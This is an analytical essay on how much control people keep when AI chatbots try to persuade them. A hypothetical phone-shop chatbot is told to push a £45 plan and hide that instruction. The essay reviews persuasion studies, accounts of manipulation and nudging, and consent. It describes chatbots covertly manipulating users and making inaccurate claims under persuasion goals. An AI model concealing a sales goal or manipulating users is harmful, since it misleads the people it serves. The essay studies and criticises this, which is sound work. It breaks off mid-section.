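# What control people should keep when an AI system tries to persuade them

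## The person being persuaded and four kinds of control

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot, to change what a person believes, feels or does. It involves three parties. The target is the person the system is trying to persuade. The AI system holds the conversation. The deployer is the company, campaign or individual that puts the system in front of the target and sets its goal, usually in written instructions that the target never sees.

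AI systems sometimes change people's minds even when nobody has given them that goal. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, describe the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who talked with the company's LaMDA model in 2022 and became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not intended. When a deployer does have such a goal, the person being persuaded is in a conversation that someone else has planned, and the practical question is how much control she keeps. Laws, company policies and interface designs offer her several kinds of control, though some have no practical effect on how she is influenced.

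For example, a customer asks the chatbot on a phone shop's website which plan to take. She uses about four gigabytes of data a month. The shop sells plans at £12, £25 and £45 a month on two-year contracts, and the cheapest would cover her needs. But the shop has instructed the chatbot to sell the most expensive plan whenever it can, and not to reveal this instruction. If the chatbot succeeds, she will pay £792 more over two years than she would on the £12 plan.

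### Reasons, manipulation and coercion

The chatbot could pursue that goal with good arguments, such as pointing out that the £45 plan includes calls from abroad. A customer who travels every month might do the sum and agree. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind call this rational persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The persuader offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these hold up when the target examines them. They define manipulation as getting around the target's capacity to reason or weakening it, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The chatbot would be manipulating the customer if it falsely said the offer ended in ten minutes. Coercion takes options away by force. The shop would be coercing her if it refused to release her old number until she signed up for the most expensive plan.

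Writers define persuasion and manipulation differently. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) limits "persuasion" to giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for both giving such reasons and manipulation, along with acts that mix the two. The broader definition suits a discussion of control better, because the customer often cannot tell during the conversation which of the two she is getting.

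Scholars also disagree about what counts as manipulation. The chatbot might write only true sentences and still never mention the £12 plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a persuader might manipulate with accurate information alone by choosing what to present, though philosophers still dispute whether manipulation consists in bypassing reason, in trickery or in pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that even rational persuasion can harm someone who lacks an important piece of information.

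Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments similar to the phone shop's set-up. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro model a covert goal and had it discuss public policy, finance or health with participants for at least five exchanges. In some conversations the model was also told to use specific manipulative tactics, and in others it was told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. The model shifted beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A regulator who counts manipulative tactics in a transcript may therefore learn little about how much the conversation influenced anyone.

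### Four controls, on paper and in use

The customer could have four kinds of control over the attempt:

- Consent: she agrees to the attempt before it begins, and could have refused.
- Awareness: she knows that the attempt is happening, and why. Identity disclosure tells her that she is talking to an AI. Intent disclosure tells her that the AI is trying to persuade her, and of what.
- Exit: she can end the conversation, the subscription or the relationship with the system.
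- Contest: she can challenge the influence, during the conversation or afterwards, and have a wrong result corrected.

A formal control is a notice, setting or right that exists but may change nothing in practice. A control is meaningful if the person being persuaded can use it easily and it changes the influence on her. It can do this without changing her decision. A customer who learns of the sales goal, checks the figures and still wants the £45 plan has lost nothing. Experimenters mostly measure the average change in opinions or choices. If a warning does not alter that average, people may have ignored it, or they may have taken it into account and still found the arguments good.

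The shop's website might include a line in its terms of service allowing the assistant to present offers, and the customer accepts the terms in the same click as the cookies. If she refused, she could not use the chat. A better design would ask at the start whether she wants sales recommendations or a plain comparison of plans. This choice matters only if the comparison option opens a chatbot without the sales instruction.

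Awareness usually takes the form of a banner stating that she is chatting with an AI assistant, but she also needs to know that the shop has set the assistant to sell the £45 plan. Intent disclosure would give her that information, ideally beside the recommendation. This may still not be enough, because to judge how far the advice leans towards the expensive plan, she needs the price list or some estimate of her own data use.

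Exit has limits, though it looks like the most solid of the four because she can close the window at any time. If the shop's telephone line opens with the same chatbot, leaving means going without an answer to the question she came with. After the sale, exit depends on the contract, and a right to cancel is worth less when she can use it only by telephone in office hours. Closing the window also doesn't change what she already believes, so if the chatbot has convinced her that four gigabytes is never enough, she will take that belief to the next shop.

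She can contest the advice during the conversation by asking whether the £12 plan would do. A chatbot with a sales goal will treat her question as an objection to overcome and keep selling. Her question would help her more if asking it showed her the cost of all three plans at her actual usage, or connected her to a second adviser with no stake in the sale. She might also complain later, but a complaint form meets the formal requirement even if the person who reads the complaint sees only a transcript full of true sentences. To correct the result, that person would also need to see the shop's instruction and have the power to move her to the cheaper plan and refund the difference.

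These controls depend on one another, and most of all on awareness. A customer who thinks the chatbot is a neutral adviser has no reason to refuse it, leave it or complain about it.

### How strongly chatbots persuade

These kinds of control matter because chatbots can change people's opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this effect, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, opinion was 9.4 points closer to the model's side than in the control group. Among people who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained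 a month later.

The researchers tried eight persuasive strategies, and telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, but it also reduced accuracy. Under this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford went on to compare AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported four experiments with 6,923 targets and 18,978 text conversations. Each target talked to either an AI or a human persuader: an ordinary online worker, a top performer from a persuasion tournament, an elite debater or a professional canvasser. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points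 further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In the last experiment, the persuaders asked targets to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Much of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. When the AI had to match the length and pace of a debater's messages, its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. By then, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

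*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found a similar result using real campaign material. A short campaign video raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and a chatbot conversation raised it by 20.3. Instructing OpenAI's GPT models to use facts made them less persuasive, so the volume of information may not be the whole explanation.

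The targets in the contest with human experts had some control. They had consented to the study, could leave after the second turn, and could argue back. But nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They were also poorly equipped to contest what they read, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

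They were also paid to take part, and persuasive conversations of this kind are rare in ordinary use. Simon expects that the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit AI persuasion. This is less of a limit for the phone shop, because its customer arrives with a question.

### How a chatbot differs from an advertisement

Unlike a poster for the £45 plan, the shop's chatbot can answer the customer's objections as she raises them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. For the later GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Knowing about the person seems to explain little of this advantage, since giving models information about people's attitudes, and in some tests their demographics, raised persuasion by less than half a point.

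A chatbot also mixes promotion with help. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) describes how people deal with ordinary advertising, often by avoiding it. They change channels, fast-forward through the breaks, and ignore web banners. This works because an advertisement is separate from the content around it. The phone-plan recommendation is itself the answer to the customer's question, so she cannot skip the pitch without skipping the advice.

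Time also matters, because companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends or partners, keep up a relationship for months. Burtell and Woodside cite the companion Xiaoice, whose sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between people. They imagine a user asking such a companion what to have for dinner and getting the name of a restaurant that has paid for the mention. Exit would be harder here than in a shop, because the user would have to give up the companion to get away from the sales pitch.

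Conversation can also work against the deployer. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) asked people to judge a restaurant from either a page on the review site Yelp or a conversation, and sometimes left out its hygiene grade. Those who learned about the restaurant in conversation rated it lower when the grade was missing, and more of them remembered that it was missing. The researchers attributed this to people's hunches about why the other party had withheld the grade. On that evidence, a customer who asks about cheaper plans and gets an evasive reply may well grow suspicious, but one who never thinks to ask has less reason to.

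### What people already know about being persuaded

That suspicion is an example of persuasion knowledge, which *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) defines as what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and about how to cope with them. A customer who knows that a shop assistant works on commission trusts the assistant's enthusiasm less. She may have no such knowledge about a chatbot, which earns no commission and whose instructions she has never seen. Intent disclosure is meant to give her that knowledge.

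Fransen and colleagues list using this knowledge as one way to contest a message, along with disputing its content and doubting its source. Forewarning, which means telling people in advance that a message is meant to persuade them, encourages them to argue back. It works better with a longer gap between the warning and the message, since people can use the time to prepare counterarguments. If the notice appears at the same time as the chatbot's first reply, they don't have that time.

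People also resist persuasion when their freedom seems threatened, which has little to do with the quality of the arguments. The psychologist Jack Brehm described this urge, called reactance, in 1966. Pressure can trigger it and push people towards the opposite of what the persuader wanted, even, as Fransen and colleagues point out, when the advice is in their own interest. A blunt warning about the shop's chatbot might turn the customer against the £45 plan in the one month when she is about to start travelling for work and would be better off with it.

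## Philosophical accounts of manipulation and nudging

A warning about the phone shop's chatbot can help only if the problem is something the customer doesn't know. Philosophers disagree about whether it is, and each of their views suggests a different remedy. Some think influence is manipulative when the persuader hides it, some when it leads the target into a mistake, and some when the persuader doesn't care whether the target sees good reasons.

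### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. Influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it even if she tried. A manipulator can plant a false belief, for example, or play on a desire or bias without her noticing.

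The argument for this definition rests on a contrast with persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. *Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024) gives the example of a university teacher who wants students to come to class during a pandemic and announces a new rule that counts online attendance as absence. If the rule is real, the students know how they are being influenced and can weigh the penalty, but if the teacher made it up, they are weighing a penalty that doesn't exist. Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence leads people to act for ends they did not choose or for reasons they would not endorse, and that this harms their autonomy even when they end up better off. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can show whether a manipulative technology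 reduces autonomy.

A more direct objection is that people often manipulate each other openly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them but still begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

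Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at concealment, and they count manipulation as successful only when the target is unaware of it. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would have manipulated her if she missed the trick, but not if she spotted it. Klenk also fears that this view would lead governments to educate the public instead of restraining the persuaders. Counting failed attempts as manipulation would answer the objection about alertness, but it would not cover Janice's father, who doesn't try to hide anything.

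If secrecy is what makes influence manipulative, thorough disclosure should make it no longer manipulative. Susser and colleagues say that people need to know who is manipulating them, what strategies the manipulator is using, and why, not just that they are a target. Zardiashvili notes a related criticism from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that it is unclear exactly what has to be hidden. For example, a customer can read every word of a shop chatbot's sales pitch without seeing the shop's instruction to the chatbot. A chatbot that revealed the instruction could still hide its technique.

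### Induced mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. On this account, the shop's chatbot could manipulate the customer without writing a false sentence, by dwelling on the misery of running out of data until she worries about a risk she hardly faces at four gigabytes a month.

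Nagging is a counterexample to the view that manipulation always works through false beliefs or misplaced emotions. A parent who finally buys a nagging teenager a new phone may have neither. Noggle responded in 2025 with the "Mistake Account", which counts giving in to this kind of pressure as a mistake because people who do so act against their own better judgment. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether this will convince other philosophers. Some parents may have sensibly decided that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone, in which case they are not acting against their better judgment.

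Supporters of this approach also disagree about whose standards count. Some, including Noggle in 1996, hold that manipulators try to induce what they themselves regard as a mistake. Others judge the mistake by an objective standard. If the shop's sales manager sincerely believes that everyone is happier with the biggest plan, the chatbot is misleading nobody by the manager's standards, but by an objective standard it is misleading a customer who needs four gigabytes.

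On this account, the remedy is to correct the mistake. Showing the customer a price list next to her actual data use might do that, even if she never learned of the sales goal.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes a definition that covers open manipulation. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals to that person any reasons she may have for doing so. The test is whether the persuader would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk's example is reminders from the meditation app Headspace, which are manipulative if the company sends them to increase use of the app no matter what, but not if it sends them to show users why they might want to meditate.

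Klenk first called this "carelessness" but prefers "indifference" in a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan very carefully.

The definition seems to cover much ordinary selling, since sellers often don't mind whether a pitch helps buyers see their own reasons. Klenk accepts this but denies that manipulation is always wrong, and suggests that it may often be permissible for parents to manipulate young children. On this view, calling the shop's chatbot manipulative would no longer show that the shop had done anything wrong, so a regulator would need a further test, such as harm to the customer.

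It is also unclear whether a chatbot can be indifferent in the relevant sense. The encyclopedia entry gives several possible answers: manipulation may require no intention at all, machines may manipulate only in a looser sense, or the fault may lie with a designer who took too little care. Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most AI systems could not grasp causality. That argument looks weaker now that chatbots can explain a tariff and compare it with a customer's usage. The question is easier to answer in the phone shop, because a person wrote the instruction to sell the £45 plan whenever possible, and that instruction shows no concern for whether the customer sees a reason to buy it.

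If indifference makes influence manipulative, disclosure does not stop it from being manipulative. A chatbot could announce that it will say whatever sells the £45 plan, and then do so. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Klenk quotes, finds manipulation without deception "more appalling than reassuring". To remedy this, the shop would have to change the chatbot's instruction, which the customer cannot do.

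### Verdicts on the phone shop

The accounts agree about some versions of the chatbot and disagree about others.

| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides its sales goal, writes only true sentences and never mentions the £12 plan | Manipulative | Manipulative if she comes to overestimate her needs | Manipulative |
| Declares its goal, then plays on her fear of running out of data | Not manipulative, unless it also has to reveal its technique | Manipulative | Manipulative |
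| Declares its goal, then repeats the offer until she gives in | Not manipulative | Manipulative only if she acts against her better judgment | Manipulative |
| Hides its goal, but sells the £45 plan to a frequent traveller by accurately describing its calls from abroad | Manipulative if a hidden intention is enough | Not manipulative | Manipulative if the shop would have used any pitch that worked |
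| Declares its goal, and may sell only by showing how a plan fits her usage | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |

The accounts differ most over a chatbot that declares its goal and then uses pressure or fear. A rule that only required the chatbot to disclose its intent would permit both tactics. The frequent traveller is a harder case for anyone who wants to ban hidden goals, because she bought a plan that suits her for reasons she can check. Susser and colleagues could still say that the shop wronged her by hiding something relevant to her decision, though she may care less about that than the customer who overpays by £33 a month does.

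### Nudges and publicity

Philosophers had a similar argument about nudges, small changes in how someone presents a choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, wanted governments to use nudges to help people choose what serves their own interests. In their best-known example, a cafeteria puts healthier food at eye level. Susser and colleagues think this nudge is plausibly manipulative, because it exploits a bias and works outside people's awareness. They don't object to nutrition labels, which encourage people to stop and think.

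In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Hansen and Jespersen (2013) break Thaler and Sunstein's defence of nudging into three claims. The first is that the setting of a choice always influences people, so opposing all influence makes no sense. The second is that people remain free to choose otherwise. The third is that policymakers should use only methods they could defend in public, a condition Thaler and Sunstein take from the philosopher John Rawls.

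Hansen and Jespersen find this inadequate. Someone who deliberately changes behaviour takes on responsibilities that an accidental arrangement of food does not create. The freedom to choose otherwise is also a weak safeguard, because policymakers use nudges precisely where people tend not to exercise it. They also consider the publicity condition insufficient. In the phone shop example, the managers might happily defend "personalised recommendations" at a press conference that the customer never hears about.

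According to Hansen and Jespersen, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch define nudges as methods that "work by making use of" flaws in how people make decisions. This feature troubles many critics. Such a method can succeed without the person ever deliberating about what moved her. Information that she weighs for herself influences her differently, even if it leads to the same choice.

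Bovens (2008) observes in *The Ethics of Nudge* that people buying a new car will often add an expensive radio, though they would never pay that much for the same radio the next day. When someone points this out, they try to be more consistent. Bovens concludes that they had been acting on a rule they could not endorse, and that their choice was not fully autonomous. Similarly, £45 a month may look small to a phone customer who has just agreed to buy an expensive handset.

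Bovens also observes that such techniques typically "work better in the dark", so the form of disclosure matters. He distinguishes between disclosing a type of nudge and making each instance detectable. *Transparency and nudging* explains that a government could record in public documents that it uses nudges and leave people to spot them, or it could make each nudge visible while people are choosing. Bovens wants a watchful person to be able, at least in principle, to unmask every nudge. A line in the shop's terms about "sales techniques" would disclose only the type, whereas a note beside the recommendation would expose the instance by saying that the shop earns more from this plan and has told the assistant to promote it.

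Hansen and Jespersen sort nudges into four kinds by whether they are transparent to the people they affect and whether they influence automatic behaviour or reflective choice. A prominent reminder to check last month's data use is transparent and prompts reflection. A brightly coloured "continue" button that leads to the £45 plan may work through habit alone, without the customer noticing. Hansen and Jespersen use transparency to distinguish manipulative nudges from others. In *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, Hansen later defined a transparent nudge as one that lets people work out who is behind it, what they intend and what means they are using. Susser and colleagues ask for almost the same three pieces of information.

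Even so, seeing an influence is different from being able to resist it. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people may be able to resist a nudge that is not transparent. Conversely, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, point out that knowing about an influence need not stop it from working, as also happened with Zaire. How often disclosure weakens a nudge is an empirical question.

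### Unavoidable framing and the hypernudge

Defenders of nudging have a good point that some framing is unavoidable. A doctor has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and even if she gives both, she must put one first. A chatbot that lists three phone plans also has to start with one.

The encyclopedia entry answers that people cannot escape all accidental influences on their choices, but this alone does not justify using such influences on purpose. It gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train. Jones cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle Jones to push a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

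This reply applies more strongly to the phone shop. The chatbot must put some plan first, but it could sort the plans by price or by fit with the customer's data use, and the shop doesn't have to leave out the £12 plan. Thaler and Sunstein also defended nudges that serve people's interests as those people judge them, but the shop chose its goal before it knew anything about the customer.

A chatbot also keeps adjusting its approach. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for digital nudging that uses data about people to reshape their choices continuously. She calls the result a "highly personalised choice environment" (quoted in Susser et al.). Bermúdez and colleagues similarly contrast traditional nudges, which are the same for everyone, with AI nudges, which vary with the person and the moment. One of their examples is Uber, which told drivers who tried to stop work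 that they were, for example, $6 short of earning $40. The target was arbitrary, but it made logging off feel like a loss.

This makes it harder to disclose each instance. Every cafeteria customer sees the same shelf, so one observant person can warn the others. The phone shop's chatbot may frighten one customer with the cost of extra data and flatter another, and neither sees the other's conversation. How much personalisation adds to persuasion is less certain. Bermúdez and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment in which advertisements matched to people's predicted personalities led to 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, but note doubts about its methods. In the political experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personalisation added very little. Disclosure remains difficult even if the gain is small, because a chatbot still writes a new pitch for every customer.

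### Meaningful human control

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Governments and researchers still have not agreed on a definition.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control, which others have applied to self-driving vehicles. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) explains its two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it acts differently when those reasons change. Under the "tracing" condition, the system's actions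 must be traceable to at least one person who understands the technology and its social significance, and who can reasonably take responsibility for those actions. That person need not be in control when something goes wrong. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer properly but is still responsible for getting into the car drunk.

The phone shop's chatbot could meet both conditions if the shop's managers are the relevant people. If they decide to promote the £25 plan next month, the chatbot will promote it. The manager who wrote the instruction knows what it does and can answer for it. The managers still control the chatbot, even though it is selling the customer a plan she doesn't need.

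The "relevant people" might also include those the system acts upon. A self-driving car should respond to a pedestrian's reasons for not wanting to be hit, even though she has no control over the car. If the customer's reasons count in the same way, a chatbot that ignores her four gigabytes fails the tracking condition. This would protect her interests but give her no control, because the shop could meet the standard by programming the chatbot to serve her well without telling her its goal or letting her refuse it.

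Kuilman and colleagues find this problem in personal AI assistants, which are meant to book travel, answer messages and negotiate contracts for their users. They imagine an assistant that leaves out plane tickets because other people's preferences outweigh its user's wish to arrive quickly. Such a system might be under meaningful control, they write, "but perhaps not under our own". The theory requires somebody to be in control, but that person need not be the user.

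They then try to turn the theory into design requirements. Users should know what the assistant must and must not do, and should be able to understand and question its course of action. Someone should be able to monitor its decisions and intervene, and users should know the likely results of its current course of action. The phone shop's chatbot would fail the first requirement because the shop has ordered it to conceal its main duty.

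The requirements are hard to apply even to an assistant that is supposed to be on the user's side. An assistant could follow the preferences its user has now, which are easier to understand but may keep her in bad routines. It could instead follow the preferences she would have with more time and knowledge. Its choices might then be better, but they would be harder for her to check, and she might accept a mistake because she assumed the assistant knew best. Asking it to explain every decision would use up the time it was supposed to save her.

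Kuilman and colleagues conclude that developers have described these assistants too vaguely for anyone to settle what duties an assistant should have, how far it should idealise its user's preferences, and how far it should favour her over other people. They expect any design to help some users and create barriers for others, because people differ in how well they can understand such a system and step in. They also warn that heavy reliance on assistants would give the companies behind them a way to extract value from users. If the phone customer sent her own assistant to deal with the shop's chatbot, she would therefore need to know what the assistant's maker had told it to do.

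## What consent to being persuaded requires

If the phone shop told the customer that its chatbot was there to sell the £45 plan, she could decide whether to let it try. Her consent could make persuasion acceptable that would otherwise wrong her, much as a patient's consent does for medical treatment. Ethicists usually require consent to be informed, voluntary, specific to the proposed act, and revocable. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) explains that people who take part in research learn a study's aims, procedure, risks and benefits, and what will happen to their data, and can almost always withdraw.

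Persuasion fits this model less well than a blood test does, because it works on the judgment a person uses to give or withdraw consent.

### Goal, method and data

A customer who opens the chat agrees to a conversation, but not to a sales goal she has never heard of. Similarly, a patient who gives blood for an anaemia test has not agreed to a drugs test on the same sample.

Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, says users should be able to separately accept or refuse the intended change in behaviour, the persuasive tools, the kinds of contact (such as text messages), and the storage and use of their data. Contact is part of the method, so there are three things to agree to: the goal, the method and the use of personal data.

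Jacobs illustrates this with an app that helps people drink less. The user sets a target, such as two units of alcohol a week, and the app asks whether she consents to it, with the options "yes", "no" and "more info". It then asks, with the same options, whether it may track her drinking, send her up to five messages a day, and use her data. The design follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who thinks people should get a small amount of accurate information and easy ways to ask for more and to change their minds.

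The phone customer might give different answers to the three questions. She could accept a sales pitch and let the chatbot look up her data use, but refuse to let it search her payment history for signs that she gives in easily.

The app's questions work because its methods are few and fixed. A company whose chatbot writes a new pitch for every customer could not list the chatbot's methods in advance. Kane sees a similar difficulty in studies that use machine learning to infer people's mental health from their phone data, because the researchers cannot fully explain how the algorithm reaches its conclusions. It may be more realistic to ask people to agree to limits on what the chatbot does. For example, a customer who cannot approve every sentence beforehand can still insist that the chatbot always mention the cheapest suitable plan.

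Consent also becomes less specific over time. Someone who signs up for a companion app in January agrees to talk to a chatbot that knows nothing about her. By June it may be able to draw on six months of what she has confided. The legal scholar Bart Custers, whom Jacobs cites, has proposed expiry dates for consent, which would make the company ask again. But a user who clicked through the first request may well do the same the next time.

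### Free agreement

Smids (2012), in *The voluntariness of persuasive technology*, treats voluntariness as the central ethical question about devices and software designed to change people. A change is voluntary if the person acts intentionally and is substantially free from outside control, such as force, threats or manipulation. Some cars sound an alarm until the driver fastens the seat belt. Smids argues that a driver who fastens it only because the noise is unbearable has been coerced, and that the alarm would be persuasive only if it stopped after a few seconds. Machines are especially prone to this kind of coercion because they don't tire. A chatbot that brings up a £45 plan in every reply applies a milder form of the same pressure, at least to a customer who can't get an answer elsewhere.

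People can act intentionally and voluntarily without careful thought, as when they cycle to the station out of habit. Smids applies this to an experiment in which participants set a thermostat, aiming for both comfort and low energy use. They used less energy when feedback came as coloured light on the wall than when it came as numbers, although they probably gave the light little conscious attention. They knew what the colours meant and shared the goal of saving energy. If the light also worked on someone who would much rather be warm, it would be moving her against her will, but Smids knew of no experiment that had tested this.

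A person must also be able to refuse without serious consequences. Jacobs imagines Miriam, an 88-year-old whose pill bottle flashes when her medicine is due and can send reports to her family. She depends on their care, so she may find it hard to deny them access, even though she fears they will use the reports to move her into a nursing home.

Jacobs argues that being able to quit an app does not remove the need for a consent procedure, because some people cannot quit freely. For example, an employee recovering from burnout may depend on an app to return to work, and employers might make staff repay the cost of an app if they stop using it.

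### The later self

A patient can prevent an operation by withdrawing consent beforehand, but withdrawing consent to persuasion after it has worked does not undo the new belief. Someone who has been persuaded may also see no reason to withdraw. Jacobs notes that users are likely to change, since that is the purpose of the technology, and concludes that withdrawing must be easy. This protects users who come to object to the persuasion, but not those whom the system has persuaded to approve of it.

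Suppose a companion app gradually persuades a user to see less of her sister. She would have refused such advice in January, but by June she says her sister was bad for her and that she is grateful to the app.

If a person's view before she was persuaded decides whether the persuasion was legitimate, nobody could ever legitimately change her mind about something she once refused to consider. A smoker who scorned the idea of quitting, and then heard a good argument for it, would have a complaint against whoever made the argument. But if the person's view afterward decides, any manipulation that works well enough is legitimate.

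It seems better to ask how the change came about and whether she would still endorse it if she knew. She might learn that the company rewards the chatbot for long conversations, and that users who see less of their families talk to it more. If she then changes her mind about her sister, her earlier gratitude was poor evidence of consent. This test is imperfect because the process she is judging has also shaped her judgment. It would help to ask her early and often, and to keep a record of what she wanted at the start, which she could show to a friend.

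The law can sometimes release a person from a contract she was persuaded to sign, even if it cannot reverse the change in her beliefs. Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, argues that English and Italian contract law overlook AI manipulation that involves no deception. A system can find or strengthen someone's motive for signing, but courts treat motives as irrelevant to whether she consented. Faraoni would have courts consider the motive and treat a contract produced by such manipulation as invalid. The customer could then get out of the contract even though she sincerely wanted it when she signed. Courts would still have to distinguish a motive created by manipulation from the ordinary effect of a good sales pitch, which is difficult when every sentence was true.

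### Persuasion that people request

Some people want a machine to persuade them. *Persuasive technologies and the right to mental liberty* mentions apps that encourage people to exercise, stop smoking or stop drinking. One of them, Sobriety Counter, shows users how much money they have saved by not drinking.

Jacobs accepts even appeals to emotion and peer pressure in such apps, on three conditions. The app must not block the user's other options or make them harder to choose, she must know that it is influencing her and how, and she must share its goal. A stop-smoking coach could meet all three. The phone shop's chatbot fails the second condition and probably the third.

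Asking to be persuaded gives only limited consent. A smoker who asks a chatbot to help her quit may tell it one evening to leave her alone because she wants a cigarette. She could be withdrawing her consent, or this could be the moment she wanted help with. Jacobs considers the worry that easy withdrawal makes it harder to keep people working toward their goal, and gives priority to voluntariness. The smoker could reduce the conflict by agreeing beforehand that the chatbot may object once and must then stop. Her request also covers only the goal she named, so it does not authorise the chatbot to sell her nicotine gum, or to make her dependent on the chatbot so that she keeps paying the company's monthly fee.

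Someone who asks a chatbot to test her belief that the moon landings were faked is making a different kind of request. She wants to find out whether she is right, and has not asked to be talked out of her belief. A deployer that tells the chatbot to weaken conspiracy beliefs by whatever works has gone beyond her request, even though her belief is false. She has agreed to a method, which is to be shown accurate evidence that she can check, including whatever supports her side. The smoker can allow looser methods, such as praise and reminders, because she has already settled on the goal. Those methods don't suit a test of a belief, because they would work equally well whichever side was right.

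Even a sincere request to be persuaded may not be enough for consent. Jacobs describes Elisa, a woman in her early twenties who exercises compulsively to burn off calories and uses the calorie counter MyFitnessPal. She chose the app and wants to lose weight, but its badges and comparisons with other users could make her illness worse. Jacobs uses the case to argue against the "golden rule" Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed in 1999, that designers should not do to users what they would not want for themselves. That rule could allow the badges, because a designer with a healthy attitude to food might accept them.

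### Boosts and self-nudges

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig use the word "boost" for help that makes a person better at deciding, instead of steering the decision. The phone shop could boost its customer by showing her how to find her monthly data use and compare it with any plan. This would work only if she took part, so she could refuse by ignoring it. She could also use the skill in a rival's shop. But whoever designs a boost still chooses what to teach, and a shop might prefer to teach the dangers of running out of data.

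Samuli Reijula and Hertwig have written about self-nudging, in which people set up nudges for themselves, for instance by keeping biscuits on a high shelf. The customer could tell her AI assistant always to list the cheapest plan first. Consent is hardly a problem here, because she chooses the influence on herself and can undo it. But she needs the time and knowledge to set it up, and the assistant will follow her instruction only if its maker hasn't given it a conflicting one.

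### Whether asking first defeats the persuasion

A common objection to requiring consent is that some influence stops working once people know about it. Under the 1999 guidelines, designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes unless doing so would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The researchers whose secret test of AI-written comments on Reddit came to light in 2025 gave a similar reason for not seeking consent first.

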